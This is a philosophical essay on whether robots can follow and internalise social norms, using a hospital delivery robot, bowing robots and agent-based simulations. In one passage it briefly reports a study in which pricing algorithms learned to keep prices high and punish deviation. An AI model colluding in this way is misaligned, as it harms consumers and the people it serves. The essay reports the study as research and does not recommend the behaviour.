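Jones and Sergot (1993), in *On the Characterisation of Law and Computer Systems*, proposed analysing computer systems in the same terms as legal systems. Those terms are useful only where what ought to happen can differ from what does happen. If programmers regiment a speed limit of 1.2 metres per second, so that the robot cannot break it, saying that the robot ought to stay below that speed adds nothing to saying that it does. For the robot, the norm has become a constraint, like the width of the corridor. It may still be a norm for the engineers, who could have set the limit higher.

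Whether the delivery robot can break the corridor norm depends on what "can" means. If the robot is 70 centimetres wide and two nurses are talking 50 centimetres apart, it cannot pass between them. But neither could a wardrobe on wheels of the same width, and nobody would say the wardrobe was following a norm.

If there is enough room but the camera misses one of the nurses and the robot drives between them, the robot has malfunctioned. *On malfunctioning software* distinguishes a dysfunction, in which a device fails to do what it is supposed to do, from a misfunction, in which it does its job but also has unwanted effects. Missing the nurse is a dysfunction, while going round both nurses and pinning a visitor against the wall would be a misfunction. Neither shows that the robot has the ability the sceptic has in mind. A porter who walks between two people because he hasn't noticed them talking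 also breaks the rule, but he needs no special ability to do so.

By contrast, the robot with a penalty of 6 in the earlier path-cost example weighed the norm against the delivery, and drove between the two people because a bed blocked the detour. The computer scientists Bench-Capon and Modgil describe software agents that rank values and use the ranking to decide both when and how to violate a norm, with road traffic as the example. A delivery robot of this kind might pass between the nurses slowly and apologize.

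A design can fix a robot's conduct and still allow it to break norms. Tesla's engineers specified in advance the seven conditions under which a car would roll through a stop sign. The sceptic can reply that the robot has no real ability to break norms, because its calculation always made it take the detour when it was open.

But an agent may not need the ability to do otherwise. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described someone who acts for his own reasons while another person secretly stands ready to make him do the same thing if he wavers. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have avoided it.

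In a similar case, a porter is pushing a motorised trolley along the corridor towards two nurses who are talking. Without telling him, the hospital has fitted the trolley with a device that will steer it round them if he heads between them. He goes round them because that is what people on the ward do and expect, so the device never switches on. He was following the norm even though he could not have driven between the nurses.

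One objection is that the porter could at least have started to turn towards the gap. Frankfurt's version avoids this because the person in the background watches for signs of what the other is about to decide and steps in before the decision. Critics reply that if the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that the decision was already determined, and if it doesn't, the person could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers still disagree about what this means for moral responsibility, but it would be odd to say that the porter stopped following the norm on the day the hospital fitted the device.

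A robot can have the same structure. Its planner chooses the detour because of the penalty, and its motor controller contains a ban that would have stopped it from cutting through anyway. The ban makes a breach impossible but does not explain the detour. The sceptic therefore cannot require that a robot be able to break a norm each time it follows one, and the argument has to rest on what explains the robot's conduct.

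### Acting because of the norm

"Because of the norm" can mean two things. In *The nature and diversity of rules*, the philosopher Vladimír Svoboda gives the example of a mother who tells her son never to climb trees in his dress uniform. The word "rule" can refer to her instruction, which somebody could print in an etiquette handbook, or to the social fact that she now demands something of her son and he recognises the demand. Svoboda complains that Bicchieri's definition of a social norm relies on the word "rule" without explaining it.

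The delivery robot does act because of an instruction in its software. The sceptic can answer that the relevant rule is the social fact that the staff expect people to go round. That expectation presumably led the hospital to ask for the instruction. But expectations also led somebody to put up the "Quiet please" sign on the wall, and the sign does not follow the norm of keeping quiet. To follow the norm, the robot would have to be sensitive to what people expect now.

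It would be too demanding to require conscious thought as well. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished obeying a rule, which involves grasping the rule and intending to satisfy it, from what he called pattern-governed behaviour. Under his 1974 definition, quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, such behaviour shows a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced", while training or selection has eliminated contrary tendencies. In an earlier essay, Sellars used the example of honeybees. Their dances have a certain shape because similar dances helped earlier colonies find food, even though no bee intends that shape.

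Sellars needed this category to avoid a regress. If children could learn a language only by obeying its rules, they would first have to understand the rules, which would already require a language.

The simulated shopper in Scheutz and Little's supermarket fits his definition fairly well, because penalties strengthened its tendency to keep its distance from other shoppers. A robot with a handwritten rule fits less well, because the pattern in its behaviour comes directly from a programmer's intention.

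Much human courtesy is also pattern-governed. A nurse who walks around people talking in a corridor while thinking about lunch is not obeying a rule in Sellars's strict sense. A sceptic who insists on that sense must deny that her courtesy follows a norm, while a looser sense may also include the conduct of some trained robots.

Waggish takes Sellars's main point to be that following a rule does not require intentionality, which would support the claim that robots can follow norms. But Sellars also gave trainers an important role. He distinguished what somebody ought to do from what ought to be the case, for example that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. Clocks have no duties, so the sentence implies that people ought to build and repair clocks so that they chime on time. Parents have a similar task with a child who is learning to talk, but the child eventually learns to correct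 other people. A trained robot that never corrects anyone is still rather like the clock.

### What counts as a mistake

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a problem about whether anything in a person or machine determines which rule it is following. He did not claim to be reporting Wittgenstein exactly, and described the problem as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*).

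Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 has to work out 68 + 57. The obvious answer is 125. Kripke invented a function called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Everything the person has said and done so far fits quus as well as plus, so the problem is to explain what makes 125 correct and 5 a mistake.

Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, applies the puzzle to computers. A machine that prints 5 may be a faulty adding machine or a working quus machine, and on Kripke's view nothing in its physical workings determines which. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, draws on a 1984 lecture by Kripke. Burgess considers its most important point to be that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to be running. People hardly notice this with ordinary machines, because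 the designers' intentions determine which program that is.

Several of Feser's readers objected, correctly, that anyone who inspects the wiring can see what a computer will do, but this does not settle whether the computer is working properly. Suppose the delivery robot's software keeps a list of the people in a conversation, with room for six. The robot has gone round hundreds of conversations. One day it meets a group of seven, leaves the seventh person off the list, and drives between him and the others. An engineer who had read the code could have predicted this, but whether it is a fault depends on what the designers intended. The short list is a bug if they wanted the robot to go round every conversation, but the robot is working properly if they wanted it to treat more than six people as a crowd and push through.

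*Kripke on functionalism and automata* disputes Kripke's conclusion, arguing that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid his criticism without becoming circular.

If Kripke is right, the standard for the robot's performance comes from outside the robot, which gives the sceptic some support. But Kripke used the argument against the theory that minds are like programs, so it applies to brains as well. The physics of a porter's brain would not settle which rule the porter is following either. Kripke's Wittgenstein looked for the answer in the community, whose members largely agree in their responses and correct people who respond differently.

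The corridor norm also depends on a community, in this case the people on the ward. If the designers had wanted the robot to push through groups of seven, it would be working as they intended and not malfunctioning, but the staff would still find it rude. It would be breaking the norm because the norm depends on what the staff expect.

*Asymmetric Communication* is therefore right to ask whether a machine takes part in a practice of correction, but the answer depends on the machine. Nurses can correct a robot only if it learns from their reactions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots will need to learn this way, because a static program cannot cope with human social situations. In unfamiliar situations, people learn partly from moral criticism.

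### What the design fixes

The sceptic assumes that a design fixes what a robot will do. In *Can't software malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that engineers lack such complete control because modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it. This does little to show that robots can follow norms, since an unforeseen crash is not norm following either.

Learning systems give a better reason to doubt the assumption. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment in which Calvano and colleagues (2020) let learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish deviations with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they arrived at different prices depending on what had happened earlier in each run. The design determined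 how the algorithms learned but not which price they ended up enforcing.

Suppose two robots work in a town where people bow when they greet each other. Engineers have hard-coded the first to bow to anyone who comes within 2 metres. The second tracks local expectations and bows only if its records show that most people in the town bow and that most expect a bow. The two normally behave identically. If their owner moves them to a town where nobody bows, the first will keep bowing, while the second will stop once its records reflect the local practice.

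The hard-coded robot keeps bowing, while the tracking robot gradually lowers its estimate of how common bowing is. Suppose the tracking robot starts as if it had seen 18 bows in 20 greetings, and bows only while the proportion is above one half. After it sees 16 greetings without a bow, the proportion is 18 out of 36, or exactly one half, and it stops bowing.

An artificial agent also has to estimate what people expect, which is harder to observe. Malle and colleagues suggest that designers supply starting values, which the agent then updates by watching and questioning people, as visitors to a foreign country do. If someone gives a greeting without a bow and nobody is offended, that is some evidence that nobody demands a bow.

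Both the tracking robot and a robot that copies what most people do will stop bowing in the new town, so the move does not distinguish them. They will act differently when what most people do differs from what people expect.

| People in the town | Hard-coded robot | Copying robot | Tracking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most bow, and most expect it | Bows | Bows | Bows |
| Most bow, but few expect it | Bows | Bows | Does not bow |
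| Few bow, but most expect it | Bows | Does not bow | Does not bow |
| Few bow, and few expect it | Bows | Does not bow | Does not bow |

Only the tracking robot's behaviour has the structure that Bicchieri describes, in which conforming depends on both an empirical and a normative expectation. The robot also stores the rule and the situations to which it applies. It is less clear that the robot prefers to bow. It does if a preference is a disposition to choose one option over another in certain conditions, but probably does not if a preference has to involve wanting something.

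The hard-coded robot fails Bicchieri's test because nothing about the town affects its bowing. A person who bowed everywhere out of private conviction would fail it too, so the test is not biased against machines. The sceptic's claim that robots do not act because of norms is therefore true of the hard-coded robot, but at least doubtful for the tracking robot.

### What the tracking robot still lacks

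A robot that learned from greetings would have to work out which parts of them people care about. If the people in the new town nod to each other and happen to be carrying umbrellas, the robot should learn to nod but not to carry an umbrella. Wynn, Satija and colleagues found in *Reading the Room* (2026) that language models are bad at this.

In one experiment, a small language model joined two other models that were answering difficult exam questions. The two models followed a hidden and deliberately silly norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". They shared their reasoning with the newcomer only when it also followed the norm, and otherwise replied "No response." A newcomer that had only a record of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even though learning it would have improved its answers.

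Newcomers did better when the researchers added a separate component for working out norms, but they also picked up irrelevant habits. In one case, the group enforced only the use of a particular symbol, but the component inferred that every message also needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Models that followed the real norm more closely tended to copy more of the irrelevant habits, and kept doing so even when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying. Wynn and colleagues note that children also copy pointless actions, but because they take them to be norms, and that they copy less when another explanation is available. Components that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less, so the excess copying may be a limit of current methods rather than of machines in general.

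Other philosophers think that tracking expectations, even successfully, is not enough. Hakli and Seibt, in *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017), summarise an account by Johannes Brandl and Frank Esken, who distinguish three stages of understanding norms. At the first stage, an agent conforms because dominant members of its group enforce a pattern, as with the treatment of infants among chimpanzees. At the second, it follows a rule because others expect it to. Three-year-olds who protest at violations have reached this stage. At the third, it understands that the rule itself applies to every case of its kind. Brandl and Esken hold that only the third stage involves a genuine understanding of norms, and they think robots are unlikely to reach it.

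The tracking robot is near the middle stage, although it does not protest when others fail to bow. The middle stage may be enough for a social norm. Someone who thinks a rule is binding regardless of what anyone expects is treating it more like a moral rule than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Brandl and Esken's final stage may therefore be the right test for keeping promises but too strict for bowing.

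In another chapter of the book, the cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard argues that an agent must have a stake in the world to establish and repair social relations, and that present robots lack this more basic requirement. He ties stakes to the way living things are organised. An organism has to keep acting to go on existing, while a robot with a flat battery can spend a year in a cupboard and then carry on as before. Bickhard concludes that today's robots only simulate social behaviour, but he allows that a robot organised similarly to living things might be genuinely social.

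### The objection that upbringing fixes people too

The sceptic can also point out that the tracking robot did not choose to respond to expectations, because engineers built it to do so. People do not choose this either. Svoboda describes how parents can establish a rule without stating it and almost without noticing. They make their son move whenever he sits in his father's chair, and they lower their voices whenever they enter a church, until he understands what they demand of him. If agents could not follow norms because of something outside their control, the boy would not be following norms.

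Engineers can specify a robot's responses in detail and change them overnight with a software update, whereas parents teach a child who already has wishes and often resists. A boy taught to leave the best chair for his father may also grow up to question the rule and reject it.

These differences affect how much freedom the agent has to question a norm, and they may matter in deciding whom to blame. But an agent can follow a norm without being fully responsible for its conduct. A four-year-old can say thank you because people expect it, long before anyone holds the child fully responsible. So the fact that somebody built the tracking robot does not show that it cannot follow norms. The sceptic would have a stronger argument from what the robot lacks, such as a stake or an ability to tell norms from habits, than from where its dispositions came from.

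### Who follows the norm, if anyone does

Someone who accepts the sceptic's conclusion can still say that the designers follow the norm through the robot. This works well for the hard-coded robot. Its engineers knew that people in the first town bowed and expected bows, and they built it to meet that expectation. This view also fits Sellars's remark about clocks, since the people who build and maintain clocks have the duty to get things right.

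The claim that the engineers, rather than the robot, follow the norm is less convincing for the tracking robot, which might learn a greeting its engineers have never heard of. The engineers could reply that they delegated the task. But if an employer tells an assistant to do whatever is polite abroad, the assistant follows the foreign norms, while the employer has only given an instruction to follow them.

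In her chapter of the book she edited with Hakli, Johanna Seibt develops the idea that robots simulate social interaction. She first rejects the view that people who interact with social robots are engaging in a kind of fiction. A child who treats a stick as a horse supplies everything that happens, whereas a robot can return a greeting or start one. She also argues that anyone who applies words such as "person" and "promise" takes on commitments as well as describing something. One either makes a promise or does not, so a pretended promise is not a promise.

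Seibt therefore replaces fiction with simulation, by which she means that a robot realises part of an interaction. She distinguishes five kinds: approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and replicating. Each component of an interaction could thus occur in six ways, including full realisation. If a greeting consists of noticing someone, bowing and acknowledging them, the robot's side alone has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations. A hard-coded robot might carry out the bow in full but only simulate the acknowledgement.

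This lets researchers compare robots without first deciding whether any of them is truly social. Seibt treats sociality as a matter of degree and intends her framework to accommodate stricter and looser accounts of it. The framework therefore does not by itself settle how much of the human process a robot must realise to follow a norm.

A third conclusion is that some robots follow norms in a thin, functional sense. Anagnou and Salge provide a basis for this, although they define norms for groups, not individual followers. On their account, a group has a norm if its members share a pattern of behaviour, maintain it by rewarding or punishing one another, and could have settled on a different pattern in similar conditions.

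Not every regularity counts as a norm under this definition. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same pool, but they do not enforce this. High-frequency traders do put pressure on one another to be faster. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links later reduced it to 8.5. But Anagnou and Salge do not count this as a norm, because every such market tends towards the greatest possible speed. Bowing does count, because two similar towns can have different greetings.

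Their definition also requires members to have a stake, but in a weaker sense than Bickhard's. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is affected or threatened. They take no position on whether the agent has motives. To test whether a group is maintaining a pattern, they would remove the members' means of affecting one another's stakes and see whether the pattern disappears.

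For a single robot, a similar test would be whether it stops bowing once people no longer care. Only the tracking robot would pass. Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated regularity" for a pattern whose social maintenance happened elsewhere. The hard-coded bow fits because the people of the first town maintained the custom and the engineers copied the result.

Of the three conclusions, the first is the most convincing for the hard-coded robot and the third for the tracking robot, provided the tracking works. The tracking robot's behaviour can still be called a simulation if "simulation" means that the robot realises only part of what people do. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a robot must have something at stake to follow a norm. Someone who agrees with Bickhard will say that a machine with nothing to lose only behaves as if a frown mattered, but behaving that way is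 enough under Anagnou and Salge's behavioural definition.

### Whether people can expect things of a robot

A nurse who expects the lift to arrive is predicting that it will. When she expects a colleague to walk around people who are talking, she also thinks that the colleague ought to. It is not obvious which of these attitudes she can sensibly take towards a robot.

Laitinen (2016), in *Robots and Human Sociality*, argues that people can have genuine normative expectations towards social robots. To deal with a robot, they have to take the intentional stance, treating its behaviour as the product of beliefs and aims. Laitinen considers it a category mistake to treat a robot fully as a person, but also finds the choice between persons and mere things too crude, and argues that social robots form a new category whose rules are still vague.

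Laitinen also argues that the normative side of social life need not depend on commitments. This helps answer a worry that Seibt's argument might raise, that the nurse is mistaken to expect the robot to go round because it cannot commit itself to doing so. She expects the same of visitors who have never agreed to it.

If social robots are a new category, the tracking robot may have learned from the wrong evidence. It recorded greetings between people, but someone who expects a bow from a neighbour may not want one from a robot. To meet Bicchieri's condition about normative expectations, the tracking robot would have to learn what people expect of robots.

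People confirm one another's worth through recognition. Laitinen also argues that robots can send real messages of recognition even though they do not recognise anyone themselves. Someone who enjoys a robot's greeting is therefore not necessarily deceived, though they would be if they took the robot for a full person.

The demands the nurse can usefully make still depend on the robot. Telling off a robot that tracks norms may change what it does the next day, but if the robot is hard-coded, she should complain to the manufacturer.

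## Compliance and internalisation in people and machines

People internalise a norm when they hold it as their own standard and follow it without outside pressure. A hospital porter who is told off for barging through a conversation may internalise the norm against doing so, or he may comply only when nurses are watching. It is less clear how this distinction applies to a robot, which does not resent having to go around the conversation.

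### How far an influence lasts

In 1958, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished compliance, identification and internalisation. People who comply go along with someone to gain a reward or avoid a penalty, but keep their own opinion. People who identify with someone adopt that person's view because they value the relationship. People who internalise a view adopt it because it fits their own values.

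Kelman tested this on Black college students in the United States in 1954, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled on school segregation. The students heard a recorded interview arguing that some Black colleges should stay all-Black whatever the court decided. Depending on the version, the speaker was a man with power over their college's funding, an admired student leader or an expert. Students who heard the powerful man tended to agree with him when they thought he would see their answers, but much less when they thought he would not. Agreement with the student leader persisted when answers were private but faded a week or two later, when the interview was no longer fresh in the students' minds, while agreement with the expert lasted best.

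A porter who complies with the norm walks around the nurses in the corridor only when the ward manager is nearby. One who identifies with the ward team does so as long as he sees himself as part of it, and may stop when he changes jobs. One who has internalised the norm continues to follow it in his next job.

### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

Kelman's distinction concerns how long an influence lasts and under what conditions, but a habit can also last for years without supervision. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a social rule differs from a habit in having an internal aspect. He described this aspect, in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Norms-like Patterns*, as a "critical reflective attitude" towards a pattern of behaviour as a common standard. People show this attitude when they criticise others and themselves, demand conformity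 and admit that a criticism was fair. Someone who only watched the corridor could predict that staff will walk around conversations and that anyone who doesn't will get a cold look, but the staff themselves treat the conversation as a reason to walk around it and the breach as a reason for the look.

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. Someone who accepts a norm is, roughly, ready to defend it in sincere discussion and disposed to act on it as a result. A person can be in the grip of a norm that they would reject on reflection. Gibbard's example was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. Many protested while they did it. On Gibbard's reading, they accepted a norm against hurting people but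 were in the grip of norms of cooperating and doing what they had agreed to do.

Internalising a norm requires both being guided by it without outside pressure and endorsing it as a standard, and a person can do the first without the second. A porter may think the norm against walking between people who are talking is silly and yet be unable to bring himself to walk between two consultants in conversation, even when he knows that neither would mind.

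A delivery robot with no language cannot accept a norm in Gibbard's sense, because it cannot discuss one. A language model would let it defend the corridor rule well, but the robot would accept the rule only if that defence also affected where it goes. In many designs, the part that generates speech is separate from the part that plans routes. If the planner has no penalty for interrupting people, the robot could explain why interrupting is rude and still drive between two nurses who are talking.

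### Railton's conditions

Peter Railton offered a more practical test in his 2006 essay "Normative Guidance". A norm guides someone only if it regulates what they do. The person must be disposed to notice when they depart from the norm, to feel discomfort when they do, and to try to conform again, even if nobody punishes the lapse and it has no other consequences. Like Bicchieri's definition, this test does not require conscious thought about the norm.

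The delivery robot with a penalty for interrupting people does not detect when it has interrupted someone, because its planner uses the penalty only to choose a route. Engineers could add a second program that checks the camera images after each journey for conversations the robot passed through.

The robot could also try to correct its lapses. If it detected one halfway through, it could back out, and it could leave a wider margin around groups on its next trip. The programmers would have to make it do this whether or not anyone complained.

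But a thermostat also detects departures from a set temperature and corrects them without any threat of punishment, and nobody thinks it is guided by a norm of keeping the room at 20 degrees. A defender of Railton could say that the thermostat is not guided by a norm because it feels no discomfort, but the robot presumably feels none either. It then remains open whether something else in the robot could play the role of discomfort.

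Discomfort after a lapse interrupts what people are doing, lasts for a while and makes them more careful. Engineers could imitate these effects with a number that rises sharply after each lapse, makes the robot slow down near groups, and falls only after the robot has properly passed several groups in conversation. If the purpose of Railton's condition is to ensure that lapses make a lasting difference to the agent, this robot comes close to meeting it, but the number is irrelevant if the condition requires a felt experience.

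Hart thought that people who accept a rule often feel bound by it, but that such feelings are neither necessary nor sufficient for the rule to exist. *Norms-like Patterns* gives feelings a larger role. It discusses accounts of norms that do not rely on normative attitudes, including Cecilia Heyes's proposal that reinforcement learning can produce both compliance and enforcement. It objects that a pattern produced only by reinforcement gives nobody a reason to conform. It conjectures that disgust, bitterness and social pain exist partly to help people create shared patterns, and that this gives people a kind of guidance even when they cannot say why they should conform. The evidence for this is limited, since the measured effects of such feelings on moral judgement are small and vary from person to person. If the conjecture is right, a robot without feelings lacks a form of guidance that people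 have before they can state any rule.

### A program that stops calculating

Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, turned the idea of internalisation into a working program, EMIL-I-A, short for "EMIL Internalizer Agent". It is a software agent that has beliefs and goals in the sense that it stores them as separate items and uses them to choose actions. It handles a norm as follows:

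1. It recognises the norm. From what others do and say, it forms the belief that a norm exists, the belief that the norm applies to it, and the belief that violators get punished.
2. It adopts the norm as a goal, at first only as a means of avoiding punishment.
3. It weighs that goal against its other goals. In the simulations it complies if it puts the chance of punishment above 30%, and otherwise breaks the norm.
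4. It internalises the norm once the norm is salient enough and the agent has repeated the calculation often enough. The goal now depends only on the belief that the norm exists, and the agent complies without calculating.
5. It keeps track of the norm's salience, and goes back to calculating if the salience falls too far.

Salience is the agent's estimate of how active and important a norm is in its group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent updates it from a weighted count of what it sees. Each neighbour who complies adds 0.33, and each whose violation goes unpunished subtracts 0.66. A punishment that comes with an explanation of the norm adds 0.99, while one without an explanation adds 0.33. The agent's own compliance adds 0.99, and its own violation subtracts the same amount.

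Suppose an agent in the corridor goes round a conversation, sees six people do likewise and two cut through unpunished, and hears a nurse explain to another offender why he was rude. The count is 0.99 + 6 × 0.33 − 2 × 0.66 + 0.99 = 2.64, so salience rises. If it goes round but sees only one other person do so, while four cut through unpunished, the count is 0.99 + 0.33 − 2.64 = −1.32, and salience falls. (The program then rescales these totals before it adds them to the running estimate.)

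### What happened when punishment stopped

The 2010 simulations had 100 agents. In each round, pairs drawn at random from all the agents played a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could then punish a partner who had defected, which took 1 unit from the punisher and 4 from the defector. Ten agents were educators, which held the norm of cooperation from the start and sent messages about it. The rest were internalisers and strategic agents in varying proportions. The strategic agents did not represent norms and repeated whichever actions had brought them the highest payoffs.

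Andrighetto and colleagues tested punishment whose likelihood stayed constant, rose steadily or fell steadily, and punishment that started or stopped partway through. They averaged each result over 25 runs and reported cooperation rates only in graphs. When punishment faded gradually, cooperation lasted longer in populations with more internalisers. When punishment stopped abruptly at step 600, cooperation stayed stable in populations with many internalisers but not in those with few. Populations with more internalisers also needed less punishment overall.

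Internalisers took about 600 steps to internalise the norm, so punishment ended at about the time they stopped needing it. The result might have been quite different if punishment had ended at step 300. Replacing strategic agents with internalisers also introduced agents that know about the norm and punish others for breaking it, so some of the extra cooperation may have come from that rather than from internalisation.

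The architecture's designers later tested it in a harder setting, with 50 agents on a network where some had many more connections than others. Agents asked one another for computing services over 20,000 steps. One norm required them always to share, and a rival norm required them to share only when they could provide good quality. The designers compared internalisers with self-interested agents that learned from their payoffs, made a quarter of their choices at random and never punished anyone. They varied the mix in steps of ten agents, and the percentage of successful exchanges rose with the number of internalisers. They again plotted the rates without giving the figures.

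The appropriate norm also changed over time in this setting. Agents had internalised "always share" while capacity was unlimited, but they switched to sharing only at good quality when the capacity of each service dropped to three clients at step 2,000. They switched back after step 5,000, when users began to accept poor quality, and changed again after step 15,000, when users became demanding. If no agent knew the norms at the start, none ever recognised them, but 10% knowing them was enough for the others to recognise them too.

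The agents could break an internalised norm in response to an urgent request, but onlookers counted this as an unpunished violation, which lowered the norm's salience. If a resuscitation team ran through conversations every hour, agents like these would gradually conclude that the norm against interruptions no longer mattered on the ward, while the nurses would know that it still did.

### What the program leaves out

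Andrighetto and colleagues define internalisation as complying with a norm as an end in itself, regardless of sanctions. Their program does something narrower, which they illustrate with a driver who repeatedly works out at red lights that stopping is better than risking a fine, and eventually stops at them without working it out. It would be odd to say that this driver now cares about the rule, because he is still acting on an old calculation about fines.

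Hart would call that a habit. Andrighetto and colleagues anticipate part of this complaint, since they reject the modeller Joshua Epstein's view that internalising a norm is simply learning not to think about it. They let the agent resume control when circumstances change. This flexibility is useful, but a flexible habit still need not involve any view about how people ought to behave.

We should not object to the behaviour just because it is automatic. Brownstein and Madva (2012), in *Ethical automaticity*, argue that some automatic dispositions contribute to praiseworthy action independently of what a person thinks on reflection, and sometimes despite it. They add in *The normativity of automaticity* (2012) that the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler exaggerated how insensitive such states are to norms. A nurse's automatic detour can be considerate, depending on how she came to make it and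 what would happen if it went wrong.

EMIL-I-A agents occasionally make a random move, and an agent that defects subtracts 0.99 from the norm's salience, three times what it adds when it sees another agent comply. The agent therefore gives the norm less weight after a lapse, whereas the person Railton describes, who is guided by the norm, would feel bad and try harder.

The program's internalised norms also depend on sanctions more than the definition allows. The sociologist John Finley Scott held that internalised norms persist only if the group never fully abandons its sanctions. Andrighetto and colleagues reject this, citing experiments in which people divided money fairly even when unobserved. Yet in their simulations, once punishment ended, strategic agents began to defect, unpunished defections lowered the norm's salience, and internalisers went back to calculating. Punishment had still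 been affecting the internalisers indirectly, through its effect on other agents.

This is a weakness in a model of conscience but quite a good feature in a model of social norms, since in Bicchieri's account following a norm is conditional on other people. Andrighetto and colleagues also found that a population of only internalisers would not be ideal, because nobody would break an obsolete norm and give the others a reason to reconsider it.

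### Robots that learn from blame

Some philosophers think that a robot's response to criticism matters more than whether it has a conscience. Setman (2021), in *A willingness to be vulnerable*, argues that people should welcome social robots into interpersonal relationships only if the robots have a capacity that works like the human capacity for norms. Setman bases this conclusion on the observations that people in such relationships can easily hurt one another, attach great importance to one another's attitudes, and tend to credit machines with more of a mind than the machines have. The human capacity for norms includes an open-ended responsiveness to correction, such as praise and blame, so obeying a list of programmed rules would not qualify.

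A companion robot might make a joke about a widower's late wife. If a friend made the joke, the widower would say that it hurt, and the friend would drop it and probably avoid others like it. A robot with fixed rules would repeat the joke until the manufacturer changed them, and the widower might take the repetition as contempt. The idea that others should learn from our complaints also supports a broader claim in Setman's dissertation, *Learning Responsibly*, that an agent is responsible only if it can learn from being held responsible and so come to meet norms it currently falls short of.

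The most serious objection is that a robot could learn from the widower's reproach without being sorry. If people already read too much into machines, a robot that takes criticism gracefully will encourage them to do so more. The widower may come to trust an affection that does not exist, and be more vulnerable than he was with the clumsy robot. This objection only partly succeeds against Setman's conclusion that robots should be welcome *only if* they have the capacity, because a critic who thinks feeling is essential can accept that condition and add another.

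It is also doubtful that every relationship needs this capacity. A man with advanced dementia may no longer be able to learn from criticism, but his family still has a relationship with him. Setman could answer that staying with someone who has lost the capacity is different from admitting a newcomer who never had it. The question matters little for the delivery robot, since nobody on the ward is likely to confide in it, though it would still help a nurse if her complaints had some effect.

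### Blame without guilt

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, sets a lower bar and admits robots to more. The argument starts from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment", which explained responsibility through the ways in which people hold one another to account, such as resentment and gratitude. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever is morally responsible belongs to the moral community.
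2. To find out what responsibility requires, we should look at what people's practices of praise and blame respond to.
3. Those practices respond to behaviour, and shape behaviour, much more than they do reasons.
4. So an agent that can reliably behave in line with moral norms is morally responsible.
5. A robot that could do this would therefore belong to the moral community.

Gogoshin devotes most of the argument to the third step. People cannot see one another's motives, and they rarely ask someone who has done the right thing why they did it. Gogoshin gives the example of a man who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment hurts him, which gives him a reason not to do it again. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not the friend resented it, so wanting to avoid resentment is different from the moral reason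 to keep a promise. Blame therefore trains people to behave, and any deeper respect for morality has to come from something else.

Strawson's own essay contains a good reply. He pointed out that if someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. People often withdraw blame when they learn what somebody intended. They have to infer intentions from behaviour, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms, but that does not mean they care only about behaviour. Gogoshin accepts that motives count when people decide on a punishment, but holds that motives matter less to the first reaction. If people often give up that reaction when they learn more, it is unclear why it should determine what responsibility is.

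Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilt or suffer from condemnation, so blaming them would leave a "blame vacuum", in which nobody can accept the blame or be forgiven. A person injured by a robot wants someone to be sorry, and a recorded apology may not satisfy them. Gogoshin replies that some people cannot give this satisfaction either, for instance because of addiction or mental illness, and proposes institutions that would compensate victims and take responsibility on behalf of those who cannot. Such institutions might well help, but if an insurance fund and a hospital manager make all the amends, it is hard to see what calling the robot responsible adds.

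Setman and Gogoshin would also count different robots as responsible. Gogoshin would include a robot with perfect fixed rules, but Setman would not, because it cannot learn from blame. A robot that learns quickly from blame but still makes many mistakes might meet Setman's condition and fail Gogoshin's test of reliability. Gogoshin does allow that designers could build in learning from negative reactions, and a reliable robot that learned this way would satisfy both tests. Neither test requires the robot to hold a norm as its own standard in Hart's sense.

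### What an observer could see

If internalisation affects conduct, the effect should be visible when the usual supports for a norm disappear. The table compares three people who all walk around groups in conversation on an ordinary day.

| Change in the corridor | Goes round to avoid trouble | Goes round from habit | Has internalised the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody who might object is there to see | Cuts through | Goes round | Goes round |
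| The ward stops telling people off | Cuts through, once this is clear | Goes round | Goes round |
| Two people are signing to each other across the corridor | Goes round only if a breach might bring trouble | May cut through, because nobody is speaking | Goes round |
| Staff agree that passing with a quiet apology is fine | Passes through | Goes round until the habit fades | Probably passes through, with an apology |

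Observing people in private, or after sanctions end, shows which of them followed a norm because they feared trouble, but not whether the others act from habit or have internalised it. Gogoshin similarly argues that conditioning works in upbringing precisely because the behaviour continues after the rewards and punishments stop, by which time it may be impossible to tell which reason motivates someone.

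New situations are more informative. A person who understands that the norm protects conversations will apply it to sign language without being taught to, while someone with a habit triggered by voices will not. A change in the norm is harder to interpret. Someone who keeps going round after everyone has agreed to the quiet apology may be acting from habit, or from a private conviction that interrupting is always wrong. Someone who switches at once may never have cared, or may have cared about being considerate to colleagues and noticed that this now requires something different. Asking them would help, as would seeing whether they apologise when nobody else is in earshot.

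### Whether the gap exists in a robot

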